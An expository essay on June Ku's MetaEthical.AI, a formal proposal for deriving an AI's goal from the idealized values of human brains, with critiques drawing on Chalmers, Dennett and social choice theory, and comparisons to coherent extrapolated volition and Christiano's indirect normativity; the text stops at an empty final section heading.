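# June Ku's MetaEthical.AI: a formal specification of human values

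## The project, and how it attributes beliefs and desires to a brain

MetaEthical.AI is a formal specification of what an artificial intelligence should value in order to act well toward humans. June Ku, who had spent time in academic philosophy, released it in 2019 as open-source code with philosophical commentary. The specification assumes a complete causal description of the world and of the adult human brains in it. It defines what each brain believes and wants, then what each person would want if they better met their own standards for what to value. Finally, it combines everyone's idealized wants into a single utility function, which ranks or scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. The later steps all depend on the first, because an AI must identify what people want correctly before it can idealize those wants.

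Ku explained the motive in the post that introduced the code, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. Ku holds that many simple ways of giving an AI human values fail because those values have a great deal of hidden complexity, and leaving out even one dimension can lead to very bad outcomes. Anyone who tries to list the principles will miss some. So Ku turns to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what makes them true, and tries to state how a machine could find the values for itself. The project also needs metasemantics, the study of what gives a word or a thought its meaning, because a machine has to determine what a brain state is about before it can determine what the person wants.

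Ku was motivated by worries from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the research institutes around them that human-level AI might come soon and then improve itself quickly, and that greater intelligence does not guarantee better ethics. Ku does not argue for these claims in the post, and adds that a reader can take the theory simply as philosophy, written in code instead of the usual mathematical logic.

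The post's one-line summary is "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment by simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, so researchers use it as a model of intelligence without limits on computing. "Friendliness" is Yudkowsky's older word for an AI being safe and beneficial. Ku presents the project as a similar ideal for an AI's goals.

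Ku wrote the 2019 code in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, and apologized for not having written it in English. A more readable outline of about 4,800 words followed within the year. Ku posted its top levels as *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, before a session with the university's AI and Philosophy working group on 4 December 2019. On 29 April 2021 Ku posted a 25-minute talk, with questions from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, that emphasized the guiding intuitions over the technical detail. The comments under that talk include a good challenge to the way Ku attributes beliefs and desires to brains.

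### What the specification starts from

Ku assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the brains in it. In replies under the first post, Ku imagined an oracle that has such a model, and thought that whole brain emulations (detailed simulations of particular people's brains) would probably work too. The outline also assumes an ontology, a list of the kinds of things the world contains. The resulting specification could define the right thing even if no one could run it.

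A causal model, in the sense Ku borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and it determines how well the meat cooks if the meat is on the grill. With the knob at 3 and everything else in place, the meat comes out well done. Now suppose someone intervenes to set the flame to 1. The rule for the flame no longer applies, but the other rules do, so in the model the meat comes out rare while the gas level stays at 3.

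This covers both what the grill did on one evening and what it would have done under other settings. Ku needs the extra information because the specification has to account for how a brain would respond to every possible input, most of which it will never receive.

### Matching a psychology to a brain

A low-level model of a brain contains physical states and a transition function that takes the brain from one state to the next, but it contains no beliefs. Ku wants to redescribe the brain as a decision algorithm, in terms of credences (degrees of belief), preferences and choices. Ku connects the two descriptions with an implementation function, which maps each brain state to a state of the decision algorithm.

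To rule out arbitrary assignments of beliefs and desires to a brain, Ku requires that two ways of getting from a brain state to a decision always give the same result. The first is to let the brain run and then translate the outcome into psychological terms. The second is to translate the brain state first and then run the decision algorithm.

An invented example is a creature whose whole brain is one cell with a charge of 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each moment it either feels a drop of water on its skin or does not. It picks up an umbrella whenever the charge ends at 2 or 3.

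| Charge now | Translation | Charge after a drop | Charge after no drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | expects dry weather | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | expects dry weather | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | expects rain | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | expects rain | 3 | 1 |

Under the proposed decision algorithm, a creature that feels a drop expects rain and takes the umbrella. If it feels no drop, it expects dry weather and leaves the umbrella. When a creature at charge 1 feels a drop, the physical route takes the charge to 3, which translates as "expects rain", and the creature takes the umbrella. The psychological route first translates charge 1 as "expects dry weather", then applies the algorithm, under which a creature in that state that feels a drop comes to expect rain and takes the umbrella. The two routes agree in this case and in the other seven.

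The translation would fail if charges 0 and 3 both meant "expects dry weather" and 1 and 2 meant "expects rain" instead. After a drop, 0 becomes 2 (rain) but 3 stays at 3 (dry). Two creatures with the same supposed expectation and the same sensation would then end up with different expectations, so no rule stated in terms of expectations and sensations alone could match the physics.

Ku credits this part of the theory to the philosopher David Chalmers, who worked out when a physical system counts as implementing a computation. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) responds to Hilary Putnam's argument that the idea of implementing a computation is empty if a loose mapping from physical states to computational ones is enough. Putnam considered an ordinary object, such as a rock, over seven minutes. Its exact physical state never repeats, so we can label all its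 states in the odd minutes A and all its states in the even minutes B. Under that mapping, the rock has run the program ABABABA. The same method works for any simple program without inputs. If having a mind is a matter of running the right program, then rocks might have minds.

Chalmers replied that for a real implementation, the mapping must hold for what the system would do in other circumstances as well as for what it did. The rock went from A to B on that one occasion, but a slight change in its surroundings might have put it in a different state. Ku similarly requires the match to hold over all possible inputs.

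The stricter condition still lets too many systems count as implementing a program. Chalmers showed that a system can easily meet it by keeping a separate trace of every sequence of inputs and having a dial-like part that stays where it is set. Such a system implements every finite-state automaton (a machine with a fixed, finite set of internal states) that has the same input-output behavior. Chalmers's example is a device that outputs zero whatever the input. With the memory and dial added, it counts as running a program that tests each number for primality and then outputs zero anyway. To fix this, Chalmers gave the states parts and required the parts to correspond to separate regions of the physical system. Brains also keep at least partial traces of their inputs, so a theory that infers minds from brains risks attributing psychologies that fit the wiring but that the brains don't have.

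### Choosing among the psychologies that fit

Ku defines a brain's decision algorithm as the one that best satisfies a list of criteria, one of which is the match. The first post groups some of the others under charity, which means preferring an interpretation under which the agent is coherent and rational.

Compression is the first item in the outline after the match. A good decision algorithm describes the brain's transition function much more briefly than a state-by-state listing would. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a reason to connect short descriptions with reality. He prints a grid of 900 dots as black and white bars and adds some random noise. One can transmit the grid dot by dot, at 900 bits, or send "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. The second message is much shorter when the noise is light, but heavy noise makes the list of exceptions so long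 that the saving disappears. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

Ku's code quantifies this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Compression also helps rule out the mappings proposed for Putnam's rock and Chalmers's zero-printing device. These mappings amount to long lists of unrelated physical states, so they save nothing if their own length is counted.

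The next criterion is probabilistic coherence. An interpretation that gives someone a 70% credence in rain and a 60% credence in no rain does badly. Ku extends the requirement to the causal models that the brain represents. If a person believes clouds cause rain, an interpretation in which seeing clouds doesn't change their expectation of rain needs some justification.

Instrumental rationality requires an agent to choose what it believes will serve its preferences. Without this requirement, we could interpret the umbrella creature as wanting to be soaked but always choosing the action it expects to keep it dry. That interpretation would fit the physics just as well as the ordinary one. Ku also applies the requirement to higher-order utility functions, which are a person's standards for what to value or how to decide.

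The last is ambition, which means that the algorithm should explain as much of the brain as possible. An interpretation that explains very little can easily make its subject look rational. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a lectern that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern is perfectly rational and stays put as predicted, but Dennett disqualifies it because this interpretation yields no prediction that we did not already have. An interpretation of a human brain that explained one reflex perfectly and left out everything else would have a similar fault.

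These criteria conflict. Real people are forgetful and inconsistent, so a reading that makes them perfectly coherent will misdescribe some of what their brains do, and one that captures every quirk will be long and make them look less rational. Dennett, whose "intentional stance" is Ku's other acknowledged source here, readily accepts this. Taking the stance means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward. Dennett thinks that in cases of self-deception or contradictory belief, there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes, and two rival interpretations may be about equally good. But he expects ties between radically different interpretations to be negligible in practice for creatures as complex as humans.

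Ku has less room for this tolerance, because the project is meant to give an AI a goal to act on, and an AI can't act on the answer that there is no fact of the matter. The problem is also most likely to arise when people are in conflict with themselves, which is when one would most want to know what they value.

### How a thought comes to be about something

So far, whoever drew up the table has chosen the labels "expects rain" and "expects dry weather". A cell's charge does not by itself represent weather. Ku treats the decision algorithm as the syntax of thought, its form without its meaning, and explains the meaning separately.

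The account starts from sense data, the brain's most basic inputs, which refer only to their own occurrence. The drop signal means, roughly, "this signal is happening". All other content consists of logical and causal combinations of such elements. "Rain" might begin as something like "whatever causes signals of this kind together with those gray visual ones". On Ku's view, the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. A more complex brain refers to outside things when, given how it reasons, "the cause of this and that sensory state" explains its behavior better than "this sensory state" does.

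Pearl's causal models supply the test of such reasoning. Suppose someone sprays the umbrella creature with a hose in plain view. A creature that merely links drops to umbrellas reaches for the umbrella. One that treats drops as an effect of rain sees that these drops had another cause and does not conclude that the streets are wet. The second creature's dynamics are hard to summarize without attributing to it a thought about something outside its body.

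Ku calls this approach neo-descriptivist, and contrasts it with causal theories of reference, on which a term refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to our use of it. The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", a stock example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, pick out the same animals but differ in meaning, so meaning must include more than reference. It also includes an intension, which *Two-Dimensional Semantics* defines as a function from possible worlds to extensions, an extension being the things a term picks out. In a world where some animals had hearts and no kidneys, the two terms would have different extensions. *The Components of Content* applies the same definition to concepts and thoughts, and Ku needs this version because a brain's desires need not be in words.

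Ku is drawn to intensions because, unlike references, they do not depend on the world outside the head. Processes inside the brain produce behavior. If the content of a desire varied with distant facts that left no trace on those processes, its role in explaining behavior would look, as Ku puts it, like "spooky action at a distance".

Nimtz (2004) disputes this kind of semantics. He associates neo-descriptivism with Chalmers and Frank Jackson, and argues that it fails for natural kind terms such as "water" and "tiger" and that the rival account of Saul Kripke and Putnam remains the best available. On that account, "water" refers to whatever substance our samples actually share, even if speakers have no description in mind that singles it out. Ku's formula partly accommodates this, since "the cause of these sensations" picks out different substances in different worlds. But the formula must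 still be somewhere in the brain's reasoning, and it must be specific enough to pick out water rather than, for example, the tap. If Nimtz is right, many ordinary concepts don't meet these requirements, and an AI that examined only the brain would learn too little about what people's desires are about.

### The thermostat and Laplace's demon

A commenter on the 2021 talk also questioned the attribution step, suggesting that human preferences are best understood as parts of our model of a human rather than as things in the human. Ku took the commenter to suspect that only microphysical states exist, and replied as a functionalist that physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role, and that those beliefs and desires are then real.

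The commenter asked what that role could be if it lay wholly inside the head. A simple thermostat has a metal spring that opens or closes a switch. Nobody can say even roughly what the thermostat's goal is without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, if the first human a superintelligence met was hooked up to a pleasure machine, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might settle on nutritious food and healthy babies. The brains would be much the same in both cases, and only the surroundings would differ.

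Ku's answer was the theory of content just described, in which simple systems refer to their own sensory states and richer ones can refer to other things as well. This works as an account of reference, but it doesn't solve a further problem with the thermostat. Even if the thermostat's goal concerns only its own spring's reading, whether it is "trying" to raise or lower that reading still depends on the wiring outside. Closing the switch when the reading is low raises it if the switch controls a heater, and lowers it if the switch controls an air conditioner.

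It is easier to attribute a goal to a brain than to a thermostat, because a brain represents what its actions bring about. Someone who flips the switch believing it will warm the room wants warmth. If the switch is connected to an air conditioner instead, that person has a false belief but the same desire. Ku's criteria refer to such represented causal models, so the reply seems sound for people, even if it leaves the thermostat with no determinate goal. The pleasure machine is also less of a problem, because Ku's AI would consult the brain's responses to all possible inputs, not only those from the situation in which it found the person.

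Dennett also used a thermostat as an example. Its control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment, so its states are hardly about heat. Dennett then imagines a thermostat that can detect shivering occupants, has enough geographical information to infer cold from "Winnipeg in December", and buys its own fuel. Each addition reduces the range of other jobs the device could do, until in practice only one interpretation fits. This supports Ku's confidence that a complex enough internal structure narrows down what its states mean. But Dennett says that nothing ever dictates a unique interpretation in principle, and the complexity in his example comes from adding links between the device and the world. His interpreter also starts from the agent's place in the world and its purpose, whereas Ku starts from the brain's causal workings.

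The commenter then raised what they called the real worry. Ku had said that we may attribute thoughts about outside things when doing so gives a better explanation, and the commenter asked for whom it had to be better. They gave the example of Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position of every particle and predicts everything from physics. The demon would predict which button a person will press better than any psychologist could, and would predict the microphysical details as well. The commenter argued that the physical explanation would always be better for the demon, which has no use for wants or beliefs.

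Ku's collected comments contain no reply to this. Decades earlier, Dennett had answered nearly the same objection from Robert Nozick, who used superintelligent Martians instead of the demon. The Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Dennett says that if they see only this, they miss the objective fact that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have counted as the same order and had about the same effect on the market. The observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance but doesn't determine how well it works.

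Ku could adopt this answer in full. Compression would then help determine which of the patterns in a brain is the mind, rather than being a convenience for a predictor with limited computing power. The demon is not short of computing power, but it could still apply the criterion if told to.

That answers the suspicion that beliefs exist only for observers of limited intelligence, but it leaves part of the commenter's question open. Many patterns in a brain are real by Dennett's test, and Dennett grants that people with different interests might attribute quite different beliefs and desires to the same person. Even the "shortest description" depends on the language it is written in, because changing the language can change which of two descriptions of similar length is shorter. So somebody has to choose the standard. Ku chooses one and writes it into the code for every brain, whereas the commenter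 would rather tell the demon to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality".

That instruction is circular. A person's standards are among the things the AI has to find in the brain, so it cannot consult them until it has settled on a way of interpreting the brain. Fixed criteria avoid this circularity, but a person who would, on reflection, reject them as a way of being understood has no say until the AI has already used them.

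## From what people want to what they should want

Even if the AI has correctly identified what someone believes and wants, it shouldn't simply give them what they want, because people often have desires they would rather not have. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) gives the example of people with racist or sexist instincts who wish they did not have them. An AI that satisfied every desire it found would serve those instincts too. So Ku treats a person's current desires as a starting point and uses the person's own standards to work out what they should want.

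### Standards and normative truth

Ku begins by observing that people decide what to value and how to make decisions, as well as what to do. They judge these choices by standards that they often don't state. Someone might hold that their concern for others shouldn't depend on how those people look, or that they should hear both sides before condemning anyone. These standards are the higher-order utility functions that the AI finds in the brain, and they score the person's choices of values and decision methods.

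People may not have worked out what their standards imply, or may have got it wrong. On Ku's view, someone should value whatever correct reasoning from their standards would lead them to value. A claim about what they should value is therefore a claim about what a certain decision procedure would lead to, and it can be true whatever they currently think. In the comments under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku accepts that people's actual moral views match the results of this reasoning rather badly, because biases shape them too. Ku adds that conscious desires and first-order views "don't matter that much" unless the standards we appeal to in reflection endorse them.

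Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, uses "idealizing subjectivism" for this family of views, on which what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. It contrasts with non-naturalist realism, which *The despair of normative realism bot* breaks into the claims that moral judgments need facts beyond the natural world to make them true and that such facts exist. Ku is a reductionist and needs no such facts, because a brain's standards, and where they lead, are enough to make a claim about what its owner should value true or false.

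Ku defends reductionism most fully in a discussion of consciousness, where the alternative was eliminativism, the view that consciousness doesn't exist. Ku finds reductionism more charitable because it interprets people as often speaking the truth, even if some of what they say needs revising. It also adds nothing to the world, only "synonyms for various combinations of the same stuff". The same argument seems to apply to the word "should".

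The view is relativist in one respect, since Ku mostly doubts that any norms bind all agents. A being with very different standards could value things that horrify us without making any mistake, and so could a human whose standards, followed perfectly, led to cruelty. The rest of us could condemn and resist that person by our own standards, but we couldn't point to an error in their reasoning. Ku's theory still allows a person to be badly wrong about their own values, so thinking something is right doesn't make it right for them. Ku expects human values to overlap a lot because of our shared evolutionary history, with subtle differences from development and environment. This is plausible, but Ku doesn't argue for it in detail.

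Ku takes no official position on what human standards are and only tells the AI how to find them, but suspects that they amount to "some specification of reflective equilibrium". Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's name for a state in which someone's general principles and particular judgments agree because they have revised each to fit the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as mutual adjustment in light of relevant arguments and theories. For example, someone who believes that people must always keep promises might also judge it fine to miss a lunch appointment to drive an injured stranger to the hospital, and will then probably revise the principle. Someone who believes that all people's suffering matters equally, but feels little about suffering far away, might keep the principle and stop trusting the feeling.

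Beisbart, Betz and Brun admit in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* that philosophers have described reflective equilibrium rather vaguely, and that one could doubt whether it can be spelled out consistently at all. They answer this doubt with a formal model in which an agent has a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematize them. This is encouraging for Ku, whose guess would be of little use if nobody could state the method precisely. But a precise model of the method isn't evidence that human brains contain it as a standard.

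Ku's guess also bears on an objection Carlsmith raises against theories of this kind: even if a person's attitudes settle how to idealize them, why should their attitudes about procedure have so much more authority than their other attitudes? A father might love his children far more than other people's and also hold that one should be impartial. If his standard simply overrules his love, many people would say his love should have prevailed. Under reflective equilibrium, his love can lead him to revise the principle of impartiality, since a principle that conflicts with a firm enough judgment is open to revision. The objection is much stronger if Ku has guessed wrong about what human standards are like.

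### Simulating a person's possible futures

Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one it would arrive at by making "more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". The decisions are about values and methods, and they are more optimal when they better meet the person's standards.

Ku first tried to extract those standards from the brain and operate on them directly, but came to think the brain was too messy for this. For example, a person might have no settled view about lying to a dying relative until they face the choice, and might then find that two of their standards conflict. So Ku has the AI simulate how the person might develop and lets the simulated brain do its own reasoning. The AI must still attribute higher-order utility functions to the brain to tell good reasoning from bad, but the standards no longer need to be tidy enough to compute with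 on their own.

In the final specification, the AI simulates all possible continuations of the person. It then combines the utility functions that they end up with, giving each continuation a weight that depends on three things:

- how well its decisions about values and methods meet the higher-order standards;
- its agential identity, meaning how far it has avoided value changes that those standards didn't cause;
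- its likelihood.

The specification includes agential identity because some of the many simulated futures could stray far from the original person. Ku compares it to personal identity and says it helps ensure that the AI uncovers your dispositions rather than those of a stranger or "a funhouse mirror distortion".

Ku's summary of the specification doesn't give a rule for combining the weights, so the following example and all its numbers are invented. Nadia cares a great deal about people in her town and hardly at all about strangers abroad. Her main standard is that she shouldn't treat people differently unless she can defend the difference. Consider three ways her life might go:

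- **Considered reflection.** Nadia reads widely, argues with friends who disagree with her, and finds that she can't defend caring so little about strangers. She comes to care about them nearly as much as about her neighbors.
- **Drift through bias.** She takes a job where her colleagues mock foreign aid. She never examines the question, but she wants to fit in, and she ends up caring about strangers even less.
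- **Brainwashing.** A cult isolates and drugs her until she values only its leader's glory and believes that one should value whatever the leader commands.

In the table, these are the only possible futures, and each one's overall score is the product of its three scores. Nadia's decisions in each continuation are scored by the standards she has at the time, so the brainwashed Nadia scores well by obeying her new standard almost perfectly.

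| Continuation | Meets standards | Agential identity | Likelihood | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered reflection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | 76% |
| Drift through bias | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.072 | 23% |
| Brainwashing | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 1% |

Without agential identity, the brainwashed Nadia's share would rise from 1% to 17%. Judging everything by Nadia's original standards instead might keep her out, but it would also count against a Nadia who had improved her standards by thinking about them, and Ku wants to allow that kind of improvement.

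The rule for combining the scores also matters. If the AI averaged the three scores instead of multiplying them, the brainwashed Nadia would get 24% of the total, even though she retains hardly anything of the original Nadia. Any sensible rule has to give a continuation almost none of the total when its agential identity is very low.

Weighting by likelihood is harder to justify. It presumably keeps freak futures from counting as much as ordinary ones. But suppose Nadia has only a 3% chance of ever reflecting seriously, a 95% chance of drifting and a 2% chance of being brainwashed. With the other scores unchanged, the drifted Nadia gets 82% of the total weight. What Nadia should value would then depend heavily on whether her life would probably give her time to think, which seems wrong for a theory about correct reasoning. Ku could avoid this by making the weight rise much more steeply with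 the quality of the reasoning.

The AI combines the values of all the continuations, instead of adopting only those of the one with the largest share. It does this with a social welfare function, a rule for combining several utility functions into one. Ku calls this a "parliamentary procedure", with the person's possible future selves as the members. In the table, the reflective Nadia has most of the votes, but the Nadia who drifted still has some influence on the result.

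### What counts as a distortion

A commenter on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* asked how anyone could tell which changes in value are distortions. Ku had listed noise, biases and mere associations as examples. The commenter replied that what one person considers a bias, another may consider a taste, and that the same question comes up for the higher-order standards. They also found it strange to treat distortions as departures from a person's true self, when quirks are a large part of what makes someone unique.

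Ku answered that distortions are changes in value "not governed by satisfying higher-order decision criteria". Ku expects noise and bias to meet this definition, but they aren't part of it. Distortion also isn't meant to cover all irrationality. The AI has to simulate a person in some set of circumstances, which will bring its own influences, and agential identity is meant to correct for them.

This deals with much of the worry about uniqueness. Only changes during the simulation can count as distortion, so a person's existing quirks are part of the starting point and survive unless the person's own standards reject them. Ku adds that even a norm shared by everyone could preserve differences between people if it took each person's current state into account.

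New tastes are a harder case for Ku's definition. Suppose someone moves to Lisbon, hears fado in a bar every week and comes to love it, though none of their standards called for this change. Ku's definition counts the new taste as a distortion, but hardly anyone would want an AI to discount it. Ku could say that most people have a standard that allows tastes acquired through ordinary experience. That may be true, but the same standard might also allow the opinions Nadia picked up from her colleagues, unless it distinguishes between good and bad ways of being influenced.

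The definition isn't circular, because the AI can identify the person's standards without knowing which changes were distortions. The criteria for attributing a decision algorithm to a brain don't mention distortion. The AI finds the standards first, and then checks whether a change in value came about through meeting them.

This makes the attribution step very hard. Someone who always ends up agreeing with the most confident person in the room might have a standard of deferring to confident people, or a bias that operates against their standards. Either could produce the same behavior in most situations. Ku's AI would have to decide between them by looking at the rest of the brain and choosing the interpretation that is simpler and makes the person more coherent. So Ku's system can answer the commenter's question about bias and taste only if those criteria can distinguish a standard from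 a bias.

Another question is how to judge the standards themselves. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues against basing an AI's values on meta-preferences, meaning preferences about one's preferences. It argues that because these are values too, evaluating them either stops at an arbitrary point or goes on forever. Ku agrees that one can only call a standard rational or irrational by appealing to another standard, but makes an exception for reflective standards, which apply to themselves. For example, a rule of keeping only the standards that survive informed criticism might itself survive informed criticism. The evaluation then stops at something the person already accepts, which is much less arbitrary than stopping where a programmer chose.

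It may stop in more than one place, though. Suppose someone was brought up to follow their elders' teaching, which includes the teaching that one should follow one's elders. They also believe in following the best argument, and they have a good argument for doing so. Each standard supports itself. If an argument persuades them to give up a value their elders taught them, the change is good reasoning by one standard and a distortion by the other. Ku describes a rejected standard as a "prima facie reason that gets overruled", but here it isn't clear what overrules it other than the weights in the specification, which Ku, not the person, chose.

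### Combining people

The AI now has a rational utility function for each adult human brain and has to combine them into one goal. The calculation includes no utility functions for children or animals, so they count only as far as the adults' idealized values include them.

Each person's values are expressed in that person's own concepts, which makes them hard to compare with other people's. Two passengers who both think "I want the last seat" have the same thought but want incompatible things. A man who wants his mother to recover and a woman who wants her neighbor Ruth to recover may want the same thing, if Ruth is his mother. So Ku first translates each utility function into the events in the world that its concepts refer to. This works well for concepts like seats and neighbors, which refer to real things. It is less clear what the AI should do for someone who wants above all for their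 grandmother's spirit to be at peace, if there are no spirits.

Ku then applies a social welfare function to the translated values, and suggests thinking of it as choosing "a center of gravity" between them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) distinguishes cardinal social welfare functions, which use numerical utilities, from ordinal ones, which use only rankings. Ku's initial version was ordinal, and a commenter pointed out that this left the AI unable to make some basic decisions, such as choosing between the middle outcome and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst.

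A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether an AI should take the middle outcome for certain or a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. If the best, middle and worst outcomes are worth 100, 90 and 0, the gamble is worth 50 on average and the AI should take the middle outcome. If they are worth 100, 10 and 0, it should take the gamble. The ranking is the same in both cases. A real AI would face this kind of choice constantly, since it would almost never be certain what its actions would lead to.

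Ku agreed that the utility functions should range over lotteries, meaning gambles with stated probabilities, as well as definite outcomes, which is the standard solution. Suppose someone is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst. On a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the middle outcome is then worth 0.9 to them.

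The method requires people's choices among gambles to meet the consistency requirements of expected utility theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI researchers need to move past several assumptions, including the use of that theory as a standard for rational agency. Ku's idealization removes only the inconsistencies that violate a person's own standards, so someone who on reflection refuses to gamble with lives, even at good odds, may never fit the theory.

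Lotteries also leave open how to compare one person with another. They show that the middle outcome is nine-tenths of the way from worst to best for this person, but not whether the distance from worst to best matters as much to this person as to the next. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes two extremes among existing theories. Some assume that precise comparisons between people are possible. Others assume that no comparisons are possible, so every outcome that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off is equally good, which would give an AI very little guidance. Pivato instead allows approximate comparisons, and shows that even very weak assumptions can narrow the choice considerably. Ku needs some such assumption both to compare people and to compare each person's possible selves, because the specification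 uses a social welfare function to combine each of these groups.

The same commenter raised another objection, which Ku answered less fully. The compromise depends on how the AI divides the world into outcomes. If the AI lists two outcomes as one because everyone agrees they are the same, the distances between people's rankings change.

An invented case with seven people shows how this could change the decision. A town can build a park, a library or a pool. Five residents rank them in that order, and the other two prefer the library, then the pool, then the park. Suppose the AI finds the center of these rankings by adding up each option's positions, with the lowest total winning. The park gets 11 (five first places and two thirds) and the library gets 12 (five seconds and two firsts), so the town builds the park. Now suppose the AI lists the pool as two outcomes, one with blue tiles and one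 with green, though nobody cares about the tiles. The park falls from third place to fourth for two residents, and its total rises to 13. The library still has 12, so the town builds it instead.

Ku replied that the initial version takes the ontology as given. That is a reasonable simplification in a prototype, but in this example the choice of ontology determines what gets built. It would matter even more with the detailed physical model that Ku assumes, in which every option divides into a vast number of variants that no human would tell apart. Moving to lotteries could help here as well. If the AI adds up numerical utilities, with each person's scale running from their worst outcome to their best, listing the pool twice doesn't change anyone's score for the park or the library.

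## Rival proposals and the reception on LessWrong

Some earlier proposals, like Ku's, described a way to arrive at an AI's goal instead of listing the values themselves, and left the AI to work out the result. They differ from Ku's mainly in how much philosophy the programmer has to settle in advance, and much of the argument about MetaEthical.AI on LessWrong was over the same question.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

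In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. The proposal applies this idea to everything people want. The AI starts from a readout of people's brains, or an approximate model of their minds, and works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further in each other's company. It then acts on the wishes that these improved people share.

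This is close to what Ku wants. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and claims this will protect others. The AI finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by the decision if he hated Steve less. So it leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Ku's AI should reach the same result, since the decision violates Fred's own standards.

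But Yudkowsky doesn't specify the central step, in which the AI does "something complicated" with what it knows about Fred's brain to produce Fred's volition. He thought that writing this step as an ordinary computer program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and expected to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent. Ku tries to specify the step in code, although only a computer with unlimited computing power could run it.

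The two proposals also treat disagreement differently. Yudkowsky's AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Strength matters as well as numbers, so a strong, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about, and if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt is supposed to fail visibly and safely. Ku instead idealizes each person's values and then finds a compromise that scores every outcome, however little people agree. An AI maximizing that score has no reason to hold back where people are divided, unless enough of them value restraint. Yudkowsky's vaguer proposal seems safer in this respect.

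### Leaving the philosophy to a simulated person

Seven years before Ku, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a precise definition of an AI's goal in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano's definition starts with a mathematical description of one person's brain and adds a description of a computer with unlimited power. In a hypothetical world, the person uses this computer and takes as long as they like to decide what would be good. The real AI's goal is whatever the person eventually settles on. The AI doesn't have to simulate this process, because it can reason about the likely result, just as we can often work out what a program will do without running it.

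Christiano didn't think this solved the problem, only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to meet the "not terrible" bar: pursuing it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. In the LessWrong discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he explained that, given the threat of catastrophe, it made sense to leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule". He expected the simulated person to start by creating a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, perhaps copies of themselves or emulations of other people.

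Commenters thought this asked too much of the person. One pointed out that whoever goes in first has to create everyone else, organize them productively and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Another worried that the simulated people might conclude that selfishness is correct and have the AI serve them instead of people outside the simulation. Christiano himself noted that the person would soon realize they were in a hypothetical situation, and might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

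A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk nevertheless liked that Christiano's design was more agnostic about metaethics, and wasn't very convinced by Ku's stronger assumptions. The commenter also raised status games, in which people's moral views depend on what earns them standing in their group. Some of these games make people want to freeze their views against further change and reflection, and the commenter asked how Ku's algorithm would handle that.

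Ku replied that status games were a bigger problem for Christiano's proposal, because it simulates the entire person, including their biases. The simulated people might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, slowly go mad in their strange circumstances, or turn into different people. Ku saw attempts to fix these problems as "epicycles trying to correct for garbage input", and thought it cleaner to understand moral reasoning precisely and extrapolate only that. Ku also didn't want to rely on any human's morality, since even the most virtuous people in history look badly flawed in hindsight.

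This reply overstates the difference, because Ku's final specification simulates whole brains too. But it also adds a way to discount the futures in which the reasoning goes wrong. That is an advantage over accepting whatever one simulated person concludes, but it depends on the person's standards. Suppose a man's group forbids him to question its creed. If he refuses to reconsider only because he is afraid of losing his friends, the AI can treat his refusal as a distortion. But if he sincerely believes that faithful people don't reopen settled questions, then refusing is one of his standards, and a future in which he never reconsiders anything may score well. Ku would need to find another of the man's standards that the refusal violates.

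### Inferring values from behavior

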